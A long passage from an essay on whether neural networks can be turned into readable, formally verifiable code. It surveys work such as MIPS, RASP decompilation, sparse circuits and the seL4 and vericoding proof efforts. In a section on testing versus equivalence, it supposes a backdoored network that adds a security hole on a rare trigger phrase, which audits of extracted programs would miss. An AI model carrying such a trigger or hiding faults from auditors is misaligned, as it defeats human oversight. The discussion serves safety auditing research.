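Only Chollet derives the absence of goals from an account of what intelligence is. Drexler distinguishes the capacity to learn from competence at a task, but his case for safety depends on dividing work into bounded services and would hold under a different definition of intelligence. Bengio and colleagues distinguish intelligence from agency, which they define as the ability to change the world to achieve goals. They don't infer that an intelligent system will lack agency, so they propose many measures to keep it out. If Chollet is right, many of their precautions against hidden agency are unnecessary.

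His account isn't specific to code, however. If intelligence is only a conversion ratio, an intelligent neural network would have no more reason to acquire goals than a program-search system would. Drexler and Bengio also allow for neural networks. The case for preferring programs therefore has to rest on the search itself, which has a visible test and a readable result. Searching through arithmetic expressions may also help because it doesn't involve learning from human writing, which Bengio and colleagues regard as one source of unwanted drives. But using a language model to guide the search brings that source back.

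## The argument that the complexity cannot be removed

A program in readable code is useful only if it is short enough for somebody to read. Squaring a number takes one line, but sceptics doubt that general competence is that simple. A generally competent system has to store a great deal of particular information, such as which mushrooms are poisonous and how people usually end a lease. If that information takes up about as much room in Python as in weights, a program that replaced a network of a trillion weights would run to millions of pages, and nobody would understand it either.

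The usual historical support for this view comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward). In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) finds much the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their systems, which helped for a while, but methods that relied on massive computation then overtook those systems. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by searching very deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical models beat entries built around knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to represent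 things like space and objects.

This history is good evidence against writing an AI's knowledge by hand. It is weaker evidence against program synthesis, because Sutton names search, along with learning, as one of the two methods that seem to keep improving as computing power grows. His remark about minds is also a judgement, since he doesn't measure how complex their contents are.

### The shortest program

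One way to measure complexity is description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the size of the shortest program that produces a given behaviour. A table of the squares of the first million whole numbers takes more than ten megabytes of text, but a one-line program can print it, so its description length is tiny. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly cannot be produced by any program that short.

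There are 2ⁿ possible records of n coin tosses, and each program prints only one of them. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs are more than ten bits shorter than the record, so fewer than one record in a thousand has a program that short.

The programming language matters little. Legg (2018) notes in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that changing the language alters description lengths by at most a fixed amount, because a program in one language can include an interpreter for another. A language with a built-in function for diagnosing pneumonia would make the diagnosis program very short, but its interpreter would have to contain the medical knowledge.

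A neural network is already a program, consisting of its weights and a short routine that does arithmetic with them. Distilling it into Python can remove redundancy, but no exact copy can be shorter than the description length of the network's behaviour. Readable code will be longer still, because meaningful names and comments take up space. There is no general procedure for finding the shortest program, so engineers who get stuck at fifty million lines can't tell whether a much shorter version exists.

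This minimum length applies only to programs that copy a network exactly. Training starts from random weights, and if some of that randomness still affects the answers, an exact copy has to reproduce it. A different program could do the job just as well without it. The relevant length for safety is that of the shortest program that is competent enough, and nobody knows how long that is for general AI.

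For some jobs, a very short program is enough. Three rules, for example, match COMPAS at predicting arrests. The sceptics' argument has little force for the well-organized data that Rudin has in mind, but it applies to tasks such as conversation or vision, where no one has found a short program despite decades of trying.

### A rough calculation

These figures illustrate the size of the problem and are not an estimate for any real system. A network with a trillion weights of 4 bits each takes up 500 gigabytes. If a line of code takes up 40 bytes, and a byte of code holds as much information as a byte of weights, writing out everything in the network as code would take 12.5 billion lines.

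Most of that may be redundant, so suppose that engineers can compress away all but 1%. That leaves 125 million lines. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need about 310 years to read them once. The 1% is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Share that engineers can't compress away | Lines of code | Working years for one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 billion | about 31,000 |
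| 1% | 125 million | about 310 |
| 0.01% | 1.25 million | about 3 |

Some of the other assumptions make the reader's task look easier than it would be. Ordinary code is repetitive, so a 40-byte line may hold only 10 bytes of information, which would quadruple the number of lines. The calculation also assumes that she understands each line the first time and still remembers it when she reaches a related line a century later.

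A team of 310 people could finish in a year. Programmers already maintain systems with tens of millions of lines, such as the Linux kernel, without any one person reading all of it. They divide the system into parts with clear boundaries, so someone working on the file system can mostly ignore the sound drivers. It is unknown whether knowledge extracted from a network would divide so neatly, and serious bugs survive for years even in software that does.

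Tegmark suggests that most weights store facts rather than algorithms, which could also reduce the work. If 125 million lines were mostly a table of facts, an auditor could check a sample. Finding no errors in 3,000 randomly chosen rows would give her about 95% confidence that fewer than one row in a thousand is wrong. That is reassuring for facts like the boiling point of ethanol, but it still allows for up to 125,000 bad rows, and one row that exempts a particular customer from fraud checks could do real damage.

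### When code is no clearer than weights

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton argues against the idea that some kinds of model are readable by nature. Lipton points out that people use "interpretable" for several different properties. In the strictest sense, a person must be able to work through every calculation from input to answer in a reasonable time. By that standard, size matters more than format, and Lipton argues that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees could be less transparent than fairly compact neural networks.

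He compares large rule lists with small networks, so his argument doesn't show that a trillion weights are as clear as an equally large program. Code may still be more transparent in a weaker sense, which requires only that each part make sense by itself. A step in a decision tree can read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", and few individual weights have a meaning that plain.

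Lipton cites a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. This was correct in the hospital data, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would get less of the treatment that had kept them alive. The rule would pass a test on the same data, but a doctor who read it would probably be alarmed. She is much more likely to find it in a list of twenty rules than in 125 million lines of code.

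Parts of a model that are easy to read can also mislead. In another of Lipton's examples, a model of flu risk might associate vaccination with higher or lower risk, depending on whether it also accounts for old age, infancy and weak immunity. The line about vaccination is readable, but a reader can't interpret it without knowing what else is in the model.

Simplifying one part of a system may only move the complexity elsewhere. Lipton reports that in his work on medical records, simple linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only with heavily engineered inputs, which made the formula easy to read but its quantities hard to understand. Rudin's finding about simple models also applies to data that has already been preprocessed, so an audit of such a model should cover the data preparation too.

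### Keeping the learner small

Sutton's essay also contains part of a reply to the sceptics. He wants researchers to build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture the world's complexity. Such a method could be far shorter than everything it learns.

François Chollet made a similar point to Carroll. He compared a large language model to GitHub, the website where programmers publish their code, and intelligence to a programmer. The programmer knows far less than GitHub contains but can write a program for a problem that nobody has seen before. Chollet said that even a first-year computer science student, who has seen few real programs, is better at this than a system that has seen every open-source program. Adding more programs to GitHub would not give it this ability.

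Chollet reportedly thinks 10,000 lines of code might be enough for general AI. If he is right, nobody needs to read 125 million lines, because the system would write a program for each task as it came up. An auditor could read the learner once, which would take 50 hours at 200 lines an hour, and people or a proof checker could verify each program before the system used it.

His analogy may understate the size of the learner. The student has seen few programs, but she has 18 years of other experience and a brain that evolution shaped. Chollet himself told Carroll that people are born with some knowledge of the world, that the brain is tremendously complex, and that nobody really understands how it works.

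Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proved a result that seems to rule out small general learners. It applies to programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and predict the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg shows that a program able to learn every sequence with a description length of up to n must have a description length of at least about n.

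The proof runs any given predictor and writes down the opposite of each guess, which produces a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong. For example, the sequence 101010… defeats a predictor that guesses 0 first and then always guesses that the last digit will repeat. The program that generates such a sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence.

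However, the sequences that require a complex learner are extremely slow to compute. Legg also proves that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit some program can output within 2ⁿ steps. After n digits, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that matches those digits to predict the next. Real environments probably contain few patterns that take longer than this to compute, so Legg's theorem doesn't show that a general learner has to be large.

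But the short predictor is too slow to use. After 100 digits, it would need roughly 10⁶⁰ steps to predict the next one. A practical learner has to use stored knowledge to avoid most of that search. DreamCoder, for example, relied on the library it had already built to find a sorting program quickly. So making the learner fast seems to require the large body of knowledge that the auditor hoped to avoid reading.

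### What the auditor gains and loses

Checking one program at a time would still greatly reduce the auditor's work. Lipton observes that a decision tree can be huge even though each decision uses only a small part of it. A tree with 30 levels of yes-or-no questions can have about a billion endpoints, but a doctor checking one patient's case needs to read only the 30 questions on its path. Similarly, someone checking whether a delivery-route program is safe to run today needs to read only that program and the library functions it calls.

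She wouldn't know in advance what programs the system will write. The code that trains a neural network is also short, often a few thousand lines, and she would learn very little from it about what the finished network will do. Lipton treats the transparency of a learning algorithm as separate from the transparency of what it produces. People can prove that training a linear model will reach a single solution, even on datasets they have never seen, but deep learning has no comparable guarantee. Auditing a program-search learner is therefore most valuable if it leads to guarantees of that kind, for example that the learner never runs a candidate program outside an isolated machine.

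Legg shows that any consistent formal system has a complexity threshold, probably around 1,000 bits. For any level of complexity above it, nobody can prove within the system that a predictor learns all sequences up to that level, even if it does. This limits proofs about how capable a learner is, but it doesn't rule out proving that the learner never uses the network connection.

Checking programs individually can also miss harm that appears only across many of them. Suppose a bank's system writes a short program for each loan application. A reviewer might find every refusal reasonable, even though the refusals fall mostly on one ethnic group. Somebody would have to compare thousands of decisions to notice this, much as they would with a neural network.

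Reading the programs also takes time. If a system writes a thousand 200-line programs a day and each takes an hour to read, 125 people working eight-hour days are needed to keep up. Proof checkers would be much faster, but each task would then need a formal specification.

Some tasks may not have short programs. A program that translates a poem has to contain a great deal of knowledge about two languages or call a library that does. Writing the program on demand doesn't shorten it, so the person who checks it has just as much code to read.

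## Turning trained neural networks into code

Several groups have tried to distill neural networks into code, which gives some evidence of how much code it would take to replace one. So far they have converted complete networks that each do one simple job, and some components of larger language models. Nobody appears to have turned a whole language model into a readable program.

### From a tiny network to Python

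In 2024, Michaud and colleagues built MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) as a first step toward the provably safe software that Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed. MIPS works on recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a running memory. At each step, the network computes a new memory from the old one and the current item, hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ), and then an output from the new memory, yᵢ = g(hᵢ). The memory h, called the hidden state, is a short list of numbers, and f and g are small neural networks.

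MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can learn the task. It varies the size of the memory and the width and depth of f and g, which gives about 75 million designs. For each design it tries, it trains five networks from different random starting weights. It moves to larger designs until one of the five gets every answer right on a test of 65,536 examples, then works backward to find the smallest design that still succeeds. The size alone can indicate how much the network needs to remember. When the task was to repeat the number that came k places earlier, the smallest successful network had a memory of k+1 numbers, just enough for the current number and the k before it.

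Next, MIPS puts the network into a standard form. The weights of a trained network look random partly because many different sets of weights produce the same behavior. For example, a memory that has to hold p and q could instead hold p+q and p−q, as long as later weights undo the mixing. MIPS applies a series of transformations that separate the mixed values without changing the outputs, then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Without this step, its program for adding the last five numbers in a list starts with memory values such as 198, −11 and 483, and updates them with formulas that mix them together. In standard form, the program has five variables. Each new number goes into the first variable, the older numbers each move down one variable, and the program outputs the total.

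MIPS then works out what the memory values represent. When Michaud and colleagues trained a network to add two binary numbers and recorded 10,000 of its memory states, the states formed four tight clusters. The four clusters encode two bits, the output digit and the carry. The clusters are unlabeled, so MIPS tries all 24 ways of matching them to the four two-bit values and picks the one that gives the shortest program.

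For tasks with larger whole numbers, MIPS looks for regular spacing instead. Suppose the memory is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbors are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides them all evenly is 1.5. The values are therefore 1.5 × {1, 2, 4, 5} + 0.2, which suggests that the network stores the whole number k as 1.5k + 0.2 and that 3 never came up in the data. Storing 0, 1, 3 and 4 with an offset of 1.7 would fit equally well, but the formulas in the next step can adjust for the difference. If the memory has several numbers, the states form a tilted grid, and MIPS uses a multidimensional version of the same method.

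At this point f and g are just look-up tables over bits or whole numbers. MIPS searches for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables and inserts them into a Python loop. For binary addition, it found the method children learn for adding on paper, but in base two. The output digit is 1 if an odd number of the three bits (the two input digits and the carry) are 1, and the next carry is 1 if at least two of them are.

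MIPS solved 32 of the 62 tasks in the benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's latest model at the time, solved 30 when the researchers asked it to write Python from examples. Each solved some tasks the other missed, 13 for MIPS and 11 for GPT-4 Turbo, and neither solved the other 19. The comparison favors MIPS in one respect, because GPT-4 Turbo had three attempts but saw only one pair of ten-item lists each time, while MIPS trained its networks on thousands of examples at every step.

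Michaud and colleagues also dropped every task that their networks hadn't learned perfectly. That is reasonable for a test of extraction, but the success rate therefore covers only networks that had found a complete solution. Even for these, the method failed on harder versions of tasks it could handle. It could extract a program for addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 to 7, and for running totals modulo 3 but not modulo 4 to 8. It could also extract a program that checks whether the last three bits contain an odd number of 1s, but not one that checks the last four.

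Some failures came from noise, since a few wrong entries in a look-up table are enough to make the search for a formula fail. In others, the network had stored a continuous quantity rather than whole numbers, for example when it had to track which digit was most common. Many tasks failed only narrowly, so better engineering would probably raise the score, but it wouldn't necessarily help with a network whose memory doesn't form distinct clusters.

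### Decompiling transformers

Today's language models are transformers, not recurrent networks. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Components called attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head gives that token and the earlier ones weights that add up to 1, then copies a mixture of their information in proportion to those weights. Other components, called MLPs, then transform the information at each token separately.

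RASP is a family of programming languages whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. One selects positions, another combines the information found there, and a third transforms each position by itself. This makes RASP a natural target for decompiling transformers. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) first translate the whole network into RASP and then cut down the resulting program.

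The translation is provably exact for transformers like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, if layer normalization, which rescales the numbers between steps, behaves like a fixed linear function. But the translated program is enormous, because it has a separate variable for every path that information can take through the network. In a network with four heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The heads add four moved copies of each variable, and the MLP then adds a transformed version of each of the resulting five. Starting from two variables, one for the token and one for its position, four layers produce 20,000. The heads compare variables in pairs, so the number of lines grows roughly with the square of the number of variables, and this network's program has 16,201,616 lines. The same formula gives more than 10³² lines for the smallest version of GPT-2,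 which has 12 layers of 12 heads.

The second stage prunes in steps to avoid writing out the full program. It removes whatever has little effect on the output and, where possible, replaces the remaining tables of numbers with simple operations. Huang and colleagues count the decompilation as a success if the program's output exactly matches the network's on at least 90% of test inputs.

The network with the 16-million-line translation had learned to find the most frequent character in a string. Pruning left three lines, which compute how often each character occurs, turn those frequencies into scores and pick the character with the highest score. A one-layer network trained on the same task had a 56-line translation, which shrank to an equivalent three-line program.

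Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. For eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and counting, at least one network still worked on the longer strings, and the decompilation method extracted a program for all eight. The networks also worked on longer strings for 14 of 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. Decompilation succeeded for nine of those 14. It failed for all the tasks and languages where the networks did not work on longer strings.

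They attribute most of the failures to the networks themselves. A network that breaks down on longer strings probably never learned a simple algorithm, so there is no short program to find. In one check that supports this, they took six networks that were almost perfect on short strings but failed on long ones, and looked for programs that only had to match them on short strings. Three of the six still couldn't be decompiled. So even when a network is right nearly every time on the kind of input it was trained on, this method may not find a short program for it.

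The method also fails in some cases. It extracted programs from the networks for brackets nested up to two, four and twelve deep, but not from the network for three, although that network also worked on longer strings. Success can depend on the random starting point of training. Of ten networks trained on the counting task from different starting points, the method could decompile only one. On the most-frequent-character task, all ten gave the same program.

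Huang and colleagues think a simple RASP program is unlikely to capture a whole language model, because the model's training data contain so much grammar and knowledge of the world. They hope such models contain small programs for particular jobs, partly because other researchers have found attention heads in real language models that do the same thing as their string-copying program. The program repeatedly looks up where the current token appeared before and outputs the token that followed it.

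### Training networks that are easier to convert

Researchers can also change the network before training so that it is easier to read afterward. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) does this with the Discrete Transformer, in which each attention head copies one number from one position and each small MLP combines only two numbers. The heads and MLPs start with a weighted mix of possible inputs, so that ordinary training works, and gradually narrow to fixed ones. The researchers then test what each head copies and search for a formula that matches each MLP.

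The Python extracted from a network that checks whether the last two bits differ is full of constants such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is 0 if the bits are equal and 1 if they differ. Zhang and colleagues extracted programs with perfect accuracy for 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, most of them from the MIPS benchmark, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also handled five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't represent. They left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, such as recognizing a palindrome. The networks in these experiments were small, and some tasks may need more layers as the input gets longer because each layer can do very little.

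Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried a different restriction on networks that predict text. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in a thousand. For each of 20 simple tasks, which involved choosing between two possible next tokens, they then deleted as much of the network as they could without losing its ability to do the task. The remaining part, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than in ordinary dense models that predicted text equally well.

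A circuit is a wiring diagram, but a small one is easy to turn into code. One circuit with 12 nodes and nine connections determines whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records which type it is. A later attention head finds the mark and copies its type.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues predicted that this method would fail on long lists, because the average falls as the text gets longer, and that unmatched brackets in an earlier comment would cause errors. Both predictions were correct, and long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit describes what the network does,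 because the researchers used it to predict mistakes that the original task hadn't revealed.

The researchers interpreted only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple and spending about a day on each. A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports separate explanations for a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models, but not for those in a dense model.

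Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, which is a serious obstacle. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models, and struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They suggest building readable models up to about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to learn which circuits to look for in other models. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with layers that translate between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which type of quotation mark had been used, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type.

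### Programs inside existing language models

The largest models in this work were ordinary ones that had not been redesigned. In June 2026, Hayes, Li and Andreas published *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, which replaces attention heads with Python functions. For each head, they recorded which tokens it gave weight to in a set of simple children's stories. They showed a summary of these patterns to a language model, mostly Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it to write a function to reproduce them from the text alone. The language model got one round of feedback on its best and worst predictions. This produced 1,664 programs, one for every head in four models, and cost about $150.

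Hayes and colleagues score a program by comparing its weights with the head's at every position, adding up the smaller weight in each pair, and dividing by the sum of the larger ones. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its weight on the first token and 0.2 on the previous one, and a program puts everything on the first token. The overlap is (0.8 + 0) / (1 + 0.2), or about 67%. So a program can score around 70% by capturing a head's main pattern and missing everything else it does.

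| Model | Attention heads | Mean overlap, program written for that head | Mean overlap, best program from the whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 144 | 46% | 69% |
| TinyLlama | 704 | 28% | 74% |
| Llama-3B | 672 | not reported | 79% |

The figures in the last column come from the study's main text, but its appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. The fourth model, BERT, reads text in both directions and was much harder to fit.

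The last two columns differ because the best program for a head was usually written for a different one. This was true of about 96% of GPT-2's heads and nearly all of TinyLlama's. One explanation is that many heads do similar things, so a few general programs fit most of them. The replacements are no less useful for this, but it suggests that the language model could rarely work out what a particular head was doing from that head's examples.

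A better test is to run the model with programs in place of some heads. Hayes and colleagues replaced the quarter of the heads that the programs fit best. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, rose by as little as 16% on average, for example from 20 to about 23. With programs of the wrong type, replacing only 5 to 10% of the heads raised it by more than 1,000%, so the test can detect bad programs.

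They also compared replacing heads with programs to deleting the same heads. Measured by perplexity, the programs did better than deletion for GPT-2 and Llama-3B at every level they tested. For TinyLlama, there was no difference until they had replaced about a quarter of the heads. On multiple-choice questions about science and everyday reasoning, they could replace 30 to 40% of heads without much loss, but for GPT-2, deletion did about as well until half the heads were gone. Many of the heads that are easiest to imitate attend mostly to the first token, and removing them has little effect on the model. So the programs capture some of what the heads do, but the number of replaced heads overstates how much.

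The programs also replace only the part of each head that determines which tokens it attends to. Neural weights still determine what information the head copies and what the MLPs do with it. Only about 14 million of GPT-2's roughly 124 million weights compute attention patterns, so replacing a quarter of the patterns replaces the work of about 3% of the weights. The method doesn't replace any of the MLPs, which researchers generally think hold much of a model's factual knowledge. Some programs may not be fully explicit either, since they could call spaCy, a language-processing library whose standard English parser is a neural network.

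### Matching on tests and being equivalent

All these methods compare a program with a network on a sample of inputs. This doesn't prove that the two are equivalent, which would require them to agree on every possible input.

For some tasks, researchers can establish equivalence. Zhang and colleagues trained a network to predict the motion of a spring, and it learned the rule yₜ = yₜ₋₁ − yₜ₋₂ + xₜ. When they hid the two previous outputs, it learned yₜ = −yₜ₋₃ + xₜ + xₜ₋₁ instead. Applying the first rule to yₜ₋₁ and substituting the result gives the second rule, so the two agree on every input from then on. A computer can also check every input for a small task. For example, it could try all of the roughly one million pairs of ten-digit binary numbers in seconds. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and no test can cover more than a tiny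 fraction of them.

Michaud and colleagues went beyond testing for one of their programs, a binary adder extracted from a neural network. They used Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for formal verification, to prove that the adder works for binary numbers of any length. The proof doesn't show that the network always agrees with the program, and the network might make mistakes on numbers much longer than the ones it was tested on.

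Disagreements between the program and the network matter less if people run the program instead. But if they keep using the network and read the program to predict what the network will do, Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies. With the 90% threshold that Huang and colleagues use, readers could be wrong about up to one input in ten.

The inputs on which the network and the extracted program disagree may also be the ones that matter most. Suppose a network writes good code but adds a security hole whenever a request contains a particular rare phrase. If no test input contains the phrase, the weights responsible for the security hole have no visible effect, so pruning will probably remove them, and the extracted program would then not add the hole. That is an advantage for someone who plans to run the program, but someone who reads it to check the network would wrongly conclude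 that the network is safe.

Circuits have the same weakness. Gao and colleagues test a circuit by freezing every other part of the network at its average value and checking that the task still works. They acknowledge that this is an imperfect measure of the circuit's faithfulness to the network, and that full confidence would need a stricter test. The exact translation into RASP would keep the rare behavior, but it is far too long to read. For now, researchers auditing a language model by converting it into code have to choose between a complete version and a readable one.

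### What would show that extraction scales

The most convincing result would be a program that replaces every part of a modest language model, such as GPT-2, and predicts new text almost as well. The program would have to be much smaller than the network, counting all its stored numbers and any libraries it uses. Otherwise, a Python file containing the original weights would qualify.

Researchers would then need to repeat this for models of several sizes. If the amount of code grew much more slowly than the number of weights, extraction would have a good chance of working for the most capable models. If the two grew at the same rate, the sceptics would be right that the code for a large model would be too long for anyone to read. As in the attention study, each replacement should also work better than deleting the same component, so that researchers don't get credit for replacing parts the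 model doesn't need.

Auditing would need its own test. One team could train networks with hidden faults, such as the security hole above, and another could extract programs from them without knowing what the faults were. If auditors with the programs found more of the faults than auditors with only the networks, extraction would be useful for checking a network that stays in use. None of the experiments described here tried this.

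A failure would be harder to interpret, because a better method might still succeed. But if large, well-funded efforts could turn only the easiest attention heads into code, that would be strong evidence against the idea. Nobody has made such an effort on a whole language model yet. Hayes and colleagues spent about $150 on programs and let the language model that wrote them revise each one only once.

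## What formal verification establishes and what it leaves open

Michaud and colleagues proved with one short argument that the adder they extracted from a network works on binary numbers of any length. Such proofs are the strongest reason to expect explicit programs to be safer than neural networks. But they can take a lot of work, and a program with a valid proof can still do harm.

### Proving that a sorting program works

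The specification for sorting requires that the output be in order and that it contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Only a program that sorts can meet both requirements. As the empty-list program showed, the first is not enough by itself. The second is not enough either, because a program that returns its input unchanged would meet it.

Insertion sort is a simple program for sorting a list of numbers. Given an empty list, it returns an empty list. Given a longer list, it sets the first number aside, sorts the rest the same way, and puts the number back just before the first one that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. Given 3, 1, 2, it sets 3 aside, sorts the rest into 1, 2, and puts 3 at the end.

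The proof starts with the empty list, which the program clearly handles correctly. The next step assumes that the program works on every list of n numbers. Given n+1 numbers, it sets one aside and, by assumption, sorts the other n correctly. It then inserts the number it set aside after all the smaller ones and before the rest, so the list is still in order and no number has been lost or duplicated. Since the program works on length 0, it therefore works on length 1, then 2, and so on for every length. A tester trying every list of just ten digits would have to run the program ten billion times.

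People write such proofs in special languages. In Dafny, a programmer writes the specification and some hints into the program, and a solver tries to work out the rest of the proof automatically. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a language popular for software that must be fast and secure. In Lean, the author supplies the steps of the proof, and a small program checks them.

A proof that a program meets its specification covers only what the specification includes. Suppose a specification for sorting requires only that the output contain the same numbers as the input, in order. Insertion sort and faster methods both meet it, although for a list of a million numbers insertion sort may need about 500 billion comparisons and a faster method about 20 million. A program that also emails the list to a stranger meets it too, if its language allows programs to send email.

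### Why Rice's theorem is less of an obstacle than it looks

Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given behavioral property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it squares its input. For any program P, we could write a new program that takes an input x, runs P, ignores the result and then returns x·x. The new program squares its input if P finishes, and never returns anything if P runs forever. A procedure that could always tell whether a program squares its input would therefore also tell us whether P finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

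The theorem does not rule out verifying AI, because it concerns procedures that must reach a verdict on every program, and a synthesizer can discard any program for which it has no proof. For example, a program might take a positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, repeat this until it reaches 1, and then return the square of the original number. Mathematicians believe that this process always reaches 1, but nobody has proved it, so nobody can prove that the program always returns a square. The synthesizer would reject it and keep x·x, which computes the square directly. Proof-carrying code also relies on being able to reject programs that lack a proof.

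The synthesizer may have to reject a faster program because it can't prove that program correct, or it may fail to find any program it can prove correct. An auditor judging somebody else's program is in a worse position, because she can't replace it with one that is easier to verify.

Rice's theorem doesn't explain why neural networks are hard to verify. A network calculates each answer in a fixed number of steps and has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer could in principle try them all, but in practice there are far too many. There are about 10²³⁶ possible black-and-white images of just 28 by 28 pixels. If developers put the network in a loop with unlimited memory, as they might for an agent, the theorem applies to it as well.

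### What it costs to prove things about code

The best-known proof about working software concerns seL4, the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can access. Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved that its 8,700 or so lines of C match a formal specification. Designing and writing seL4 took about two person-years, but the proof took about 20, including 11 for work specific to seL4. The proof is about 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of code. It rules out classes of failure, such as a program writing data into memory that belongs to another, provided that the hardware, the compiler and some hand-written low-level code work correctly.

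The earlier rough calculation for a trillion-weight network gave 125 million lines of code as its middle case. At 20 person-years per 8,700 lines, a proof about that much code would take nearly 290,000 person-years, so program-based AI needs machines that can write proofs.

Language models have become much better at writing formally verified code. The success rates from the 2025 vericoding benchmark count a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best single model in each language did considerably worse. Most of the benchmark's tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

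*AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a harder set of 77 classical algorithms, with equivalent specifications in all three languages. Many require reasoning about a whole data structure. A red-black tree, for example, is a way of storing data that stays fast only if every path down from the top passes through the same number of black nodes. Proving that one small rearrangement preserves order is fairly easy, but proving that a complete insertion preserves the balance is much harder.

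| Benchmark and model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 vericoding benchmark, any of nine models | 82% | 44% | 27% |
| 2025 vericoding benchmark, best single model | 68% | 31% | 18% |
| AlgoVeri, Gemini-3 Flash | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| AlgoVeri, GPT-5.3 Codex | 43% | 12% | 12% |

The models could revise their work after seeing error messages. Results on contest problems were similarly modest. *AxDafny* (June 2026) reported verified solutions for 28% of the hardest problems in its Dafny benchmark.

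Within months, proofs became much easier to get when the code and the specification were supplied. VeriContest, a set of contest problems in Rust, comes with both. GPT-5.5 had produced an acceptable proof for only 14% of the problems in a single attempt. By October 2026, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems for all 1,007 problems. This took about 35 hours and cost $1,792. The median time per proof was 3.4 minutes.

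One of the programs reverses the digits of a number. It tracks the digits left to process and the result so far, so for 123 the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). Opus 5.5 proved the program correct by showing that, at every step, continuing from the current pair gives the right final answer. It found this argument itself in about two minutes.

Serbanuta and colleagues make the verifier they tested, so they have an interest in the result, but Lean's proof checker confirmed every proof. They also gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest published proofs in the benchmark's original language, Verus. With up to ten attempts each, it solved 49, though it may have seen the published proofs in training. The translation of the specifications into a form their tool accepts is less certain. Test suites could confirm only 658 of the 1,007 translations, and AI agents reviewed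 most of the rest.

These programs are short and self-contained, while the parts of a kernel share memory and can interfere with one another, so we can't conclude that a proof like seL4's now costs a few thousand dollars. Serbanuta and colleagues say they don't yet know how well their results carry over to customers' software, where somebody has to write the specification from scratch.

### What people can prove about a network

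The annual competition VNN-COMP tests tools that prove things about neural networks directly. In a typical problem, the tool receives an image classifier, an image and a limit on how much each pixel may change. It has to prove that no permitted change alters the classifier's answer, or find one that does. Other problems concern small networks that warn aircraft of collisions. A tool might have to prove that such a network never gives the all-clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

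Most tools calculate limits on each neuron's output. For example, a tiny network might add the outputs of two neurons, one that outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, and one that outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. For x between −1 and 1, the sum never exceeds 1, because at most one neuron is active at a time. But each output can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so adding these limits only shows that the sum is between 0 and 2. A tool can find the tighter limit by treating positive and negative x separately, but each neuron it splits this way can double the number of cases. The collision networks have 300 such neurons each.

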